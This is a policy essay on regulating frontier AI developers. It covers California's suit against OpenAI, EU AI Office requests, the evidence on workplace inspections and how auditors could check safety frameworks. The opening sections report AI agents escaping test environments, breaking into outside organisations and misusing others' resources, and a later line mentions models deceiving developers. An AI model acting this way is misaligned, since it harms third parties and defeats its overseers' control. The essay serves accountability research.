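California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI over the attack and then sued the company on November 16 (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, but failed to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's resources. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

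In its largest AI case, the state sued under its older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Its new AI law, SB 53, appears in neither the complaint's caption nor its opening allegations. SB 53 could still play a part, because the unfair competition law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, and plaintiffs often prove one by showing a breach of another law. The state may have chosen the older laws because they let it base its case on what OpenAI told the public and the danger the company created, without proving which sentence of which framework OpenAI broke.

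Bonta's office also says in the complaint that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications that described selected incidents in general terms. It accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. But according to the complaint, OpenAI did admit to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

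That figure is hard to interpret. "Lost control" is the Attorney General's phrase, and the 80 cases could range from an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website to something like the Hugging Face attack. Telling these apart requires the incident records, which the state says OpenAI withheld. An inspector with a right to read the incident log on the premises would have had the answer in a day or two. The state will now have to seek it through a lawsuit, in which it can ask a judge to order the release of documents and can question employees under oath. These powers are probably stronger than any in the Convention, but the state can use them only once it has decided to sue, months after the event.

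OpenAI does not deny that the attack happened. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's formal answer was not due before mid-December. Its earlier public account, which the attorneys general quote, described an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced attacks. OpenAI might therefore defend the missing safeguards by arguing that a developer cannot measure how well a model hacks if safeguards stop the model from trying. That argument would be weaker against the charge that nobody was watching.

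### The EU's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published in August, that the Commission had used the new powers for the first time "this week", which fits Mätzler's date. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (September 1, 2026) seems to describe the same requests.

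The EU's AI Office sent information requests to more than 30 companies, according to MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. It asked about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Providers of the most powerful models had to answer extra questions about systemic risk.

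The requests were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company does not have to answer a simple request, although it can be fined for answering falsely. Article 91 makes no such distinction. The provider "shall supply" the information, so ignoring a request because of its title would be risky.

OpenAI and Anthropic then received requests about specific incidents. Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but that the office judged them insufficient. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and might open them that month or in January.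 A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

After four months of enforcement, the AI Office had asked many questions but published no finding that any developer had broken its own framework. Four months is not long for a regulator. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. But a finding in 2029 about a test in 2026 would come too late to affect the model tested.

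The AI Office also has few staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit that evaluates models at 36 people, roughly one for each company that received a request. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* puts the number working on AI safety across the whole Office at 40. The organisation Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* A small staff makes written requests attractive because the company does most of the work, but it also makes a careful check of the answers less likely.

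### Models still in testing

Both sets of incidents happened during tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to them. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. If these exclusions cover the incidents, the AI Office might have no power to impose penalties for them.

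They may not cover everything. OpenAI's test involved two models, and the letter from the attorneys general describes only one of them as unreleased. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which Stan calls OpenAI's flagship. Testing a model already on sale is not pre-release testing, although the Commission would need to establish that the tested version was the one on the European market. Bloomberg's sources suggested more broadly that the escapes could show a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Act calls for companies to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, and a provider must notify the Commission of a very large model within two weeks of learning that it will cross the computing threshold, which may be long before release.

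The Act's exclusion also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which could describe an agent breaking into a real company. This argument looks weaker, because the Act uses the phrase for planned trials of a system in its intended setting, and nobody planned the break-in.

The outcome matters because developers carry out much of what their frameworks promise before release. Even on the narrow reading, the AI Office could examine that period later. Once a model is on the market, its provider must have assessed its risks properly, and officials can ask for the test records that prove it. The narrow reading would mainly protect models that a company keeps for internal use and never sells, which may include its most capable ones.

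### Inspectors who stay

Some regulators avoid arriving late by keeping inspectors on site. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, usually keeps at least two resident inspectors at each one. Under 10 CFR 50.70, the plant must give them office space and, once they have passed the usual security and safety checks, "immediate unfettered access" equivalent to that of regular employees. Plant staff may not announce that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. Residents move on after a limited number of years so that they don't grow too close to the plant.

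A resident inspector can check the order of events, which caused so much trouble in the disputes over OpenAI's framework. Someone who attends the daily meetings knows whether a safety question came up before or after a decision. At an AI developer, a resident could watch a round of testing begin, read the results on the same day as the staff, and sit in on the release decision. Placing two residents at each of six developers would take only 12 people, a third of the number in the EU's evaluation unit.

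Inspectors can miss a serious problem even when they work on site. Resident inspectors worked at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for years while leaking acid ate through the reactor's steel lid. When workers discovered the cavity in March 2002, only a thin inner lining was holding back the pressure. The plant's operator later agreed to pay $28 million and admitted that employees had knowingly given the NRC false information about the plant's condition. The inspectors had access to the building and the records, but they relied on the company to describe a part of the reactor that was hard to inspect directly. Much of an AI developer's work is also hard to inspect directly.

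Bank examiners have even broader powers. Federal examiners may examine all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. At the largest banks, teams of examiners work on site all year. At Wells Fargo, staff under pressure to meet sales targets opened millions of accounts that customers may never have authorised. In 2017 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's main federal supervisor, reviewed its own conduct and found that its examiners had known in early 2010 of some 700 whistleblower complaints about abuse of the sales incentives, but had not pressed the bank to find the cause. It did not penalise the bank over the practice until 2016. Broader access rights would not have helped, because the examiners already had the information and failed to act on it.

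Nuclear operators and banks accept this supervision because they cannot do business without a licence or a charter, but frontier developers need neither. New York comes closest to the banking approach because its new AI office is in the department that examines the state's banks and insurers. The department's examiners could teach the AI office their methods, but the office would still need the legal power to use them.

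### The federal proposals

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which is law. The news site Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

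The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. This is the nearest American equivalent to the resident inspector, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would instead require a developer to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so evaluators working under it would have to measure a company mainly against its own framework and state law.

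If a developer needed approval to release a model, it would have a reason to hand over records quickly. A developer that answers a subpoena slowly loses little and may gain time, as OpenAI allegedly has in California. Under an approval requirement, every week it withheld test results would delay its own product, so the regulator would not need the power to raid its offices. This advantage disappears for models the developer uses only internally, unless the law requires approval for internal use too. Evaluators inside the company could cover that use, which is a reason to combine them with an approval requirement.

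### Trade secrets, model weights and expertise

Developers object that inspectors would see their most valuable secrets, such as training methods that a rival could copy from a few pages of notes. Article 15 of the Convention addresses this concern for labour inspectors by binding them to secrecy, and the EU's rules on AI evaluations impose similar duties. The Commission must protect business secrets that it obtains in proceedings, and outside experts must commit to confidentiality and maintain security protocols. Banks routinely give their examiners comparably sensitive information. The need for secrecy is therefore a poor reason to deny officials access, though it is a good reason to restrict what they publish. Those restrictions mean that the public must take the regulator's word for what it found, much as it now takes the company's word.

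The security of model weights is a more serious concern. Someone who steals the weights has the model and can strip out its safeguards. Every additional person or computer with access gives a thief another way in, and a government office that held several developers' weights would attract foreign intelligence services. But officials checking whether a company followed its process usually need test results, monitoring logs, approvals and people to question, and seldom the weights. If they do have to examine a model, they can do it on the developer's own machines, so that no copy leaves the building.

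The EU's power to have logging switched off makes intruders harder to detect, because developers use the same logs to find them. A spy who had taken over an official's account would benefit from the missing logs. The regulation limits the power to what is necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. The EU and the developer could also keep an encrypted log that neither could open alone, and open it only if they suspected a theft.

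Recruiting experts may be the hardest problem, because people who understand frontier models can earn far more at the companies that build them. The AI Office can draw on a panel of independent scientists, which held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on October 9, 2026 (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*). It can also appoint outside experts, but it must take into account their contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Many of the best evaluators regularly work with developers, so a strict reading of this rule would exclude much of the available talent, while a loose one would weaken the claim to independence.

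An inspectorate could ease the shortage of specialists by dividing the work. Judging whether a biology test was hard enough to reveal a dangerous capability takes a specialist, but a competent investigator with some training in software could establish whether the test ran on the final version of the model, whether the monitoring was switched on, and whether the person named in the framework signed the release. Governments already employ people to do this sort of work in drug factories and banks. They could hire and train a few dozen more within a year or two, and call on specialists only when inspectors find a technical question in the records.

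## What inspections have achieved in workplaces and factories

A few dozen inspectors could visit every frontier developer several times a year, which is far better coverage than labour inspectorates have ever had. OSHA and its state partners oversee about 8 million American workplaces but can visit less than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). In recent years OSHA has counted about 1,850 federal and state inspectors, or one for every 4,300 workplaces.

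Brazil had about 2,400 inspectors in 2016, over a fifth fewer than in 2011. *When the Inspector Knocks at the Door* (Lira, Freguglia and colleagues, 2026) puts this at 0.52 inspectors per 10,000 formal workers, compared with 0.8 in South Africa and 0.2 in Mexico. The American figure would be about 0.14, but OSHA's inspectors enforce only safety and health rules, while Brazil's also check employment records, payroll contributions and child labour. With so few inspectors, an inspectorate has to choose which workplaces to visit, and how it chooses affects what it finds.

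### Four ways to choose a site

A complaint gives the inspector a specific lead from someone who has seen the problem. In the 2015 fiscal year, employees' complaints prompted 9,037 of federal OSHA's roughly 35,800 inspections (Li and Singleton, 2017, *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*). Referrals from other people prompted another 4,705. Inspections of this kind only happen when somebody recognises a violation and dares to report it, so a lack of complaints could mean either that a site is safe or that its workers are afraid to speak up.

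Deaths and catastrophes prompted 912 visits. An inspector who arrives after an accident knows that something went wrong and can trace it to a missing guard or a skipped check. The attack on Hugging Face gave California's investigators a similar starting point. But these visits happen only after the harm, and a company that breaks the rules without causing an accident never gets one.

An inspectorate can also target the sites it predicts are most dangerous, usually based on their industry and past injuries. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* reports that when OSHA relied on injury rates alone, it visited many firms that complied fully and missed others that under-reported their injuries or whose hazards had not yet seriously hurt anyone. The last group matters most for frontier AI, because the worst harms that the frameworks address have not happened yet.

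Random selection is usually an inefficient way to find violators, but it is the best way to learn how common violations are, including at sites that nobody suspects. It also lets researchers measure what a visit achieves. Levine, an economist at Berkeley, explained to a House subcommittee in June 2012 why other comparisons mislead. Inspected sites often look worse than the rest because inspectors go where the danger is. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year whether or not anyone visits, so a simple before-and-after comparison overstates the effect of inspections.

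### California's random inspections

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these employers with 409 that inspectors had not visited. Each uninspected employer was in the same industry and region as its inspected match and, if there was more than one candidate, was the closest in size.

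Injuries at the inspected firms fell 9.4% relative to the controls, and the cost of injuries fell 26%. The 95% confidence intervals, converted from the study's logarithmic scale, are about 2% to 16% for injuries and 8% to 40% for costs. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied.

The researchers took their injury figures from workers' compensation claims rather than the logs that OSHA makes employers keep. Inspectors often find gaps in these logs and tell employers to keep better ones, so the recorded injury rate can rise after a visit even as the workplace becomes safer. In the late 1980s OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, and the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants then more than doubled. Similarly, if a regulator's inspectors pressed AI developers to log every escape from a test environment,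 a higher count the next year might only mean that the logs had improved.

Reviewers for the US Department of Labor rated the study's causal evidence as moderate, although Levine compared the study to a clinical trial. The researchers did not know which firms had been in Cal/OSHA's lottery but were not selected, so they had to assemble a control group afterwards. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms they visited. The reviewers still concluded that inspections caused at least part of the improvement, because the inspected firms and the control group had followed similar trends beforehand. The sample covered only single-site firms in California with at least ten employees, in hazardous industries.

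### The federal lottery

OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting programme, which ran from 1999 to 2014, provided a larger test. Each year OSHA collected injury figures from tens of thousands of workplaces and put about 3,500 of those with the highest rates on a primary list and about 7,000 more on a secondary list. If a local office could not visit every site on its list, it entered the number it could manage, and software picked that many sites at random. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used the lists from 2001 to 2010, and this time the researchers knew which sites had not been picked.

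Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the research, reports that the sample had 13,251 workplaces. Being randomly selected for inspection reduced injuries that kept someone off work by 3% over four years. For the sites that inspectors actually visited, the estimate was 4%. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). The published paper gives a larger reduction of 9%, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection, over five years.

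The gap arises largely because OSHA did not follow the lottery closely. According to the appendix by Johnson and colleagues, inspectors had reached only 18% of the chosen sites by the end of the first calendar year, and 73% a year later. Four years after that first year ended, they had also visited 28% of the unchosen sites. Comparing the two groups therefore understates the effect of a visit. The 4% estimate corrects for chosen sites that inspectors never reached, but not for unchosen sites that they visited. The researchers' later estimates try to correct for both, which is difficult because inspections of unchosen sites mostly came later.

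Even on the lower estimate, the inspections were good value for the public. Each cost OSHA about $3,400 and prevented an average of 0.8 serious injuries. The researchers put the social cost of one such injury at about $54,000. This comparison leaves out what employers spent fixing hazards.

Li and Singleton studied the same programme by comparing workplaces whose injury rates were just above the cutoff for the primary list with workplaces just below it, rather than by using the lottery. The two groups were otherwise much alike, but those above the cutoff were 23 percentage points more likely to get an inspection under the programme. Li and Singleton found that an inspection reduced injuries involving time off, restricted duties or a job transfer by about 20% in the following year. They found no effect in later years or on other measures of injury. The improvement was clearest in manufacturing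 and less evident in health services.

The appendix to the lottery study largely explains the gap between 20% and 9%. When Johnson and colleagues tried the cutoff method, they got about 22%. That method measures the effect only on sites near the cutoff and only one year later, while their main figure covers the whole range of sites over several years. The results also depend on the sample. Li and Singleton found no significant effect when they used only the data that OSHA collected in 2007, and an earlier study by Summit Consulting had found the same.

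Reviews of the wider literature are also favourable but less precise. Mischke and colleagues (2013), in *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries*, concluded that inspections reduce injuries in the long term but not the short term, and that the size of the effect is uncertain. Li and Singleton found the reverse, and it is still unclear how long the benefit of a single visit lasts.

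*A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety regulatory enforcement* (Tompa and colleagues, 2016) found strong evidence that inspections with penalties are effective, but did not find strong evidence for inspections without them. The federal studies cannot easily separate the two kinds of inspection. At Li and Singleton's cutoff, the share of sites that received a penalty rose by 15 percentage points, so about two-thirds of the extra visits apparently led to one. The 20% is therefore the effect of visits that usually ended in a fine, and no AI regulator has yet imposed a fine under the new laws.

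### Threats and targeting

Regulators hope that the fear of a visit will improve behaviour at sites they never reach. Johnson and colleagues looked for this effect in the federal programme and did not find it. Among the sites that inspectors had not been assigned to visit, those just above the cutoff had no fewer injuries afterwards than those just below it, although the chance of an inspection was 31 percentage points higher above the cutoff. This is probably because OSHA did not tell employers they were on the list until an inspector arrived, so the higher chance of a visit could not deter them. A frontier developer would know that it was on the list, so the federal result is weak evidence about whether the prospect of a visit would affect it.

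The same researchers asked whether OSHA could have prevented more injuries by visiting different sites. They trained prediction software on half of the lottery sample and tested it on the other half. They estimate that OSHA could have averted up to twice as many injuries by sending the same number of inspectors to the workplaces where a visit would prevent the most. Inspecting the sites with the most predicted injuries would have averted nearly as many.

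OSHA had used injury rates from two years earlier to choose which sites to inspect. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2024) point out in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* that a bad record does not guarantee that a site is among the most dangerous today. But the gains from choosing sites with machine learning are simulated, and the software was trained on thousands of past inspections. An AI regulator would have no comparable record and would have to rely on judgement.

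### Extra inspections in Gujarat

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, that showed how much judgement is worth. The researchers persuaded the state's environmental regulator to double the rate of inspection for a randomly chosen group of plants. The regulator also had to allocate the additional visits at random. Each team consisted of an environmental engineer and a scientist, according to J-PAL, a research network that runs field experiments.

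The policy succeeded by the usual administrative measures, but compliance rose only slightly. Plants in the group were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and to be cited for breaking pollution standards. However, Duflo and colleagues reported in an early version of the study that the regulator was no more likely to identify extreme polluters, whose emissions were five times the limit.

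The reason seems to be that officials already knew roughly which plants were dirtiest. When they could choose which plants to inspect, they visited half of them less than once a year and the ones they expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. Using a statistical model of how plants and officials behaved, Duflo and colleagues estimate that the inspections officials chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The officials' information was still poor, and better monitoring of emissions would have helped them further.

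Random inspections achieved more in the United States because both lotteries drew from employers already known to be risky. In Gujarat, many of the extra visits went to plants that officials had good reason not to inspect. Random selection seems to work best within a carefully chosen group.

The experiment also suggests that counting visits and citations is a poor way to judge an inspectorate. Both doubled in Gujarat without a great improvement in enforcement. The EU's AI Office could similarly send twice as many requests for information, find twice as many late filings, and still miss the one developer that had skipped an important test.

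### Norwegian home care

The study that most resembles the AI problem took place in Norway's home-care services for elderly and disabled people. Norwegian law requires employers to identify hazards, assess the risks and document what they do about them, which is close to what a safety framework requires of an AI developer. In 2019, labour inspectors visited services in one randomly chosen group of municipalities, ran workshops for a second group, and left a third alone. The trial included 96 municipalities, 30 of them in the inspection group.

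Johannessen, Knardahl and colleagues (2022) report in *Do regulatory tools instigate measures to prevent work-related psychosocial and ergonomic risk* that inspectors found breaches in 28 of the 29 municipalities they reached, with an average of seven in each. All 28 received at least one formal order. Among managers who had taken or planned measures to improve working conditions, 77% in the inspection group said the measures included identifying hazards and assessing risks, compared with 48% in the group that was not inspected.

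Garshol, Knardahl and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of the Labour Inspectorate Authority's regulatory tools*, asked employees about matters such as workload, support from managers and heavy lifting before inspectors' visits and again 6 and 12 months afterwards. They found no significant benefit from inspection. Their 2024 follow-up, *Effects of the Labor Inspection Authority's regulatory tools on physician-certified sick leave*, found no significant effect on health or sick leave either.

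These null results don't rule out a modest benefit. Only 42% of the employees answered the first questionnaire, and about two-thirds of those dropped out before the end. The pandemic began before the last answers came in. The services also had three weeks' notice of each visit, and a single inspection may be too little to change how a service runs.

Still, Garshol and colleagues give a persuasive reason why inspections might prevent falls but not stress. An inspector with a checklist can see that a railing is missing, and everyone knows how to fix it. The causes of stress and strain at work are harder to see, and it is often unclear what would help. The same is true of an AI model that might deceive its developer, so ordering the developer to carry out a missing risk assessment would not necessarily make the model safer.

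The Norwegian result is encouraging for the narrower purpose of checking whether organisations follow a required process. Ordinary inspectors using a standard checklist found breaches almost everywhere they went, and managers said they then did more of what the law required.

### Costs to employers

In California, Levine and colleagues found no sign that inspections reduced employment. Their confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.5% to a rise of 5.8%, so a large loss of jobs is unlikely. Their estimate for sales is less certain, and its interval includes a fall of 8%.

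Brazilian employers reacted more strongly. Lira and colleagues used records of about 1.3 million inspections between 2007 and 2017 to compare establishments that had just been inspected with others inspected later. Employment fell by 7.8% within three years, mainly because employers hired fewer people. Even establishments that received no penalty shrank. Existing workers at the inspected establishments were no less likely to have a formal job in the long run. Wages grew more slowly for those who stayed, while those who left tended to move to better-paying firms.

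The difference probably lies in what the inspectors enforced. Brazilian inspectors can make an employer pay overdue payroll contributions, which raises the cost of keeping staff, whereas Cal/OSHA deals with hazards. Almeida and Carneiro (2012), in *Enforcement of Labor Regulation and Informality*, found that where Brazilian inspections were frequent, formal workers in effect paid for their legal benefits through lower wages. Wages at the bottom of the scale could not fall, so formal jobs there became more attractive to people working off the books. IDB's *How Does the Enforcement of Labor Market Regulations Affect Informality and Firms* reports that Brazilian firms registered fewer trademarks after an inspection, a sign that they were innovating less.

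How an inspection affects an employer may also depend on how expensive the problem is to fix. *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement* (Watson, 2025) compared American plants that OSHA fined after surprise inspections with similar plants that it inspected but did not fine. Plants with fines below $100 per worker later employed about 5% more people than the unfined plants and were half as likely to close. Those with higher fines employed about 1% fewer people and were 70% more likely to close. Watson suggests that small fines tend to be for hazards that managers would have profited from fixing anyway, such as lead dust on work clothes that only needed washing.

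Some breaches of a safety framework, such as a missing signature or an incomplete log, are probably cheap to fix. Fixing others would require a developer to repeat weeks of testing before a release. A company should have little economic reason to resist inspections for the first kind of breach, but a strong one to resist inspections for the second.

### Inspecting ten companies instead of thousands

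Nobody will be able to repeat these studies on frontier developers. The federal trial covered over 13,000 sites, and the average control site had more than four serious injuries a year, yet the planned analysis still narrowly missed significance. There are only about ten frontier developers, and the catastrophes their frameworks address may never happen. A sensible regulator would also inspect all of them, which would leave no uninspected companies for comparison.

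Inspectors can count broken promises more easily than they can measure catastrophic risk. Each test, approval or log that a framework requires can be a unit of inspection, as a workplace is for a labour inspectorate, and a single developer might have hundreds of them. An inspector could check a random sample of *n* records. If a fraction *p* of all the records is missing or false, the chance of finding at least one bad record is roughly 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 5% of the records bad, a sample of 60 would turn up at least one about 95% of the time.

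Random sampling is much worse at finding a single serious lapse. If a company has 1,000 records and only one is false, a sample of 60 has a 6% chance of including it. The same problem arose in Gujarat, and the remedy is similar. Inspectors should check every record behind a release decision, follow up every lead from staff, and use random samples for the rest. The random samples would still be useful because they would show how common breaches are where nobody suspects them.

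Inspectors of AI developers could also look at test results that fall just below a threshold. In the federal study, Johnson and colleagues checked whether employers had understated injuries in their reports to stay off OSHA's list, which would have produced a cluster of sites just below the cutoff. They found no such cluster. Karnofsky described similar pressure on Anthropic's staff when a finding of dangerous capabilities would have triggered a costly pause. There are too few AI models for a statistical test, so inspectors would have to review each near-threshold result individually.

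Frequent visits would also create a threat that the federal programme lacked. A developer that knew inspectors would come every year would have a reason to keep its records in order. It could also tidy them up just before a visit, so the inspectors should vary the dates. They could also choose at random each year which commitments to examine closely, and later compare how well the company had kept those with how well it had kept the others. The comparison would be imperfect, because staff who expected a check on one promise might become more careful about all of them. But it would provide some evidence of whether the visits changed anything, at almost no extra cost.

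These studies mostly do not establish how often inspectors miss violations at the sites they visit. A 9% fall in injuries means that the visits had an effect, but not that the inspectors found most of the violations. For anyone relying on a clean report about an AI developer, the miss rate matters more than the average effect on injuries.

A regulator with few companies to oversee could estimate how many breaches its inspections miss by sending two teams to examine the same records separately. Suppose one team finds 20 breaches, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's breaches. If it also found about half of all breaches, there are about 30 in total, of which the two teams together have found 25. Statisticians use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many workplace injuries go unreported. The estimate is too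 low if some breaches are hidden too well for either team to find, so the regulator should treat it as a minimum. OSHA could hardly inspect many of its 8 million workplaces twice, but an AI inspectorate could do so at every developer.

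## How an auditor would check a developer's work

Accountants have detailed standards for checking whether a company kept its promises. Equivalent standards for AI safety frameworks are still being developed, but the basic method carries over fairly easily. An auditor first works out what the company promised and when each promise applied. Two teams can compare the breaches they found only if both tested the same promises. The auditor then looks for evidence that the company kept each promise. The best evidence is in records that the people responsible for the promise could not have written or changed.

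### Turning the framework into a list of checks

The auditor first builds a timeline of the framework's versions. Saved copies are more reliable for this than the company's own account of its revisions, since Zhu found that such accounts left most material changes unclear.

The auditor must also know which document the audit covers, because Anthropic, for one, has a separate framework for legal compliance. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers an exchange in which Nathan Calvin of Encode complained that the legal framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended it as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, an audit of that framework would not cover a promise to test models before staff use them.

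Illinois law may offer a way round this. The section that the auditor must check also forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and it does not limit the ban to statements in the framework. An auditor could therefore test a developer's claim that it had evaluated a model before using it internally, even if the claim appeared only in a blog post.

The auditor next breaks the text into things they can check. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, suggest doing this with controls, which are specific policies, processes or technical measures that reduce a risk. They give the example of a company whose objective is to keep its safety case accurate after it releases a model. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The controls might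 include naming two people to monitor the safety case, reviewing possible threats every quarter, and holding a meeting after each release. The auditor tests a random selection of controls for each objective and notes any deviations.

Controls make a vague promise testable, but the company, or a firm it hires, would design them before the review. Every control could be in place and the safety case could still be badly out of date, if nobody at the meetings had read it. The auditor should also look for direct signs of failure, such as a capability that staff discovered after the release but the safety case still rules out.

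Some promises are too vague to check even this way. For these, Homewood and colleagues would let the reviewer report that there was not enough information to determine compliance, which is more honest than giving a pass. Financial auditors have a similar option, called a disclaimer of opinion.

Finally, the auditor needs a list of the events that triggered a duty, such as a training run that crossed a threshold, the first use of a model by staff, a public release or an incident. A company can get this list wrong without meaning to. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three break-ins, which it disclosed in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth break-in, from January. Staff came across the set in August while assembling records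 for METR. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Even a careful auditor would have found no sign of the fourth incident in the original 141,000 transcripts. The incident was discovered because an outsider asked for the records and someone had to compile them.

### An example: did the tests come before the first use?

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to evaluate every new model for dangerous capabilities before its own staff use it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on a "pre-internal-deployment review process", so at least one company has a roughly similar procedure.

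The auditor must define some terms before reading any logs. "Model" might include every copy saved during training, or only finished versions. "Use" presumably excludes the evaluators' own testing, which has to come first. "Evaluate" could mean starting the tests or finishing them. If the framework doesn't define these terms, the auditor should get the company's interpretation in writing and, if another interpretation is more natural, report the results under both.

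The auditor would compare two sets of records. The servers that run models for staff log each request, so the auditor can find the first time that anyone outside the testing team used each model. The evaluation system logs when each test started and finished. Teams often rename models, so the auditor should match the records by a fingerprint computed from the contents of each model file. Any change to the file changes the fingerprint, so a compressed copy that engineers made to run faster would have a different one, and the company would have to show which tested file it came from.

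The results for four imaginary models might look like this:

| Model | First use by staff | Tests finished | What the auditor does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | March 12 | March 9 | Check that these were the tests the framework required |
| B | April 2 | April 6 | Treat as an apparent breach; ask who used the model in those four days, and for what |
| C | May 20 | No match, but tests on an earlier version finished on May 8 | Read what the framework allows one version's tests to cover |
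| D | No entry | June 15 | Find out whether nobody used the model or the usage log is incomplete |

To resolve the case of model D, the auditor needs a third record that another team keeps for its own reasons, such as the computing cluster's usage log. If the cluster ran model D for thousands of chip-hours in June, and the tests account for only a few hundred of them, somebody was also using the model for something other than the tests.

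Independent records also make a cover-up harder. A manager could easily backdate the form that approved model B, but would also have to alter the server log, the cluster accounts and the list of who had permission to use the model to match. That would probably take the help of several teams. The auditor should find out who can edit each log and whether the system keeps a history of the edits. At a frontier developer, the auditor must check this for AI agents as well as people, because agents now do much of the engineering.

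A short program could run this comparison for every model, so the auditor would not need to sample. But the comparison would show only the order of events. Someone would still have to read the files to learn whether the tests were the right ones, whether anyone looked at the results, and whether the person named in the framework approved the model's use.

### How many files to read

There may be too many files for an auditor to read them all. An auditor who draws a random sample can use the same formula as an inspector: if a share *p* of the files is faulty, a sample of *n* files will include at least one faulty file with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If 2% of the files are faulty, an auditor who reads 100 has about an 87% chance of drawing at least one faulty file, and would need to read about 150 to raise that chance to 95%.

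By the same arithmetic, an auditor who finds no faults in 100 files can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of all the files are faulty, but cannot say that none are. The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every faulty file they read. An auditor who recognises only half of them has a 63% chance of finding one in 100 files, rather than 87%.

Sampling is of little use for release decisions because developers make so few of them. If a developer made eight in a year and one was faulty, an auditor who examined two at random would have a 25% chance of picking the faulty one. Examining seven would still leave a 12.5% chance of missing it, so the auditor should examine all eight.

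None of this helps if nobody made a record, because a random draw can select only what is on the list. If a developer used nine models and tested eight, the testing team would have eight complete files, and an auditor who read every one would find nothing wrong. Auditors can check whether the recorded tests took place by starting from the test files and looking for the underlying computer runs. To find missing tests, they have to start from the server log and look for the matching test files.

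Some events leave no record. A manager may tell an engineer in a corridor not to bother with a test, or a specialist may object to a release and give up when nobody replies. The auditor can learn about these only from the people involved.

### Interviews and repeated tests

For model B, the auditor would interview the engineer who ran the tests, the person who approved the model's use, and someone on the team that used it. Each should give an account alone and before seeing any documents, because people tend to fit their memories to the paperwork. Honest accounts will differ on small points, so the auditor should follow up the differences that matter, such as disagreement over whether the test results had come in when the approver signed.

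Homewood and colleagues expect some staff to hold back, perhaps because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up would change anything, or worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. Many staff also stand to gain financially if the company releases a model on time. Homewood and colleagues suggest remedies such as private interviews, anonymous surveys and clear instructions from management about what staff should tell a reviewer. A promise of anonymity offers little protection in a testing team of six, so it would be better to interview all six routinely.

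They also advise companies to review their own compliance before the audit and fix any problems they find. This saves time and may well improve compliance, but it also gives staff a chance to fill in missing forms. The auditor should therefore ask for each document's edit history, because a form completed after staff heard about the audit is weak evidence of what happened at the release.

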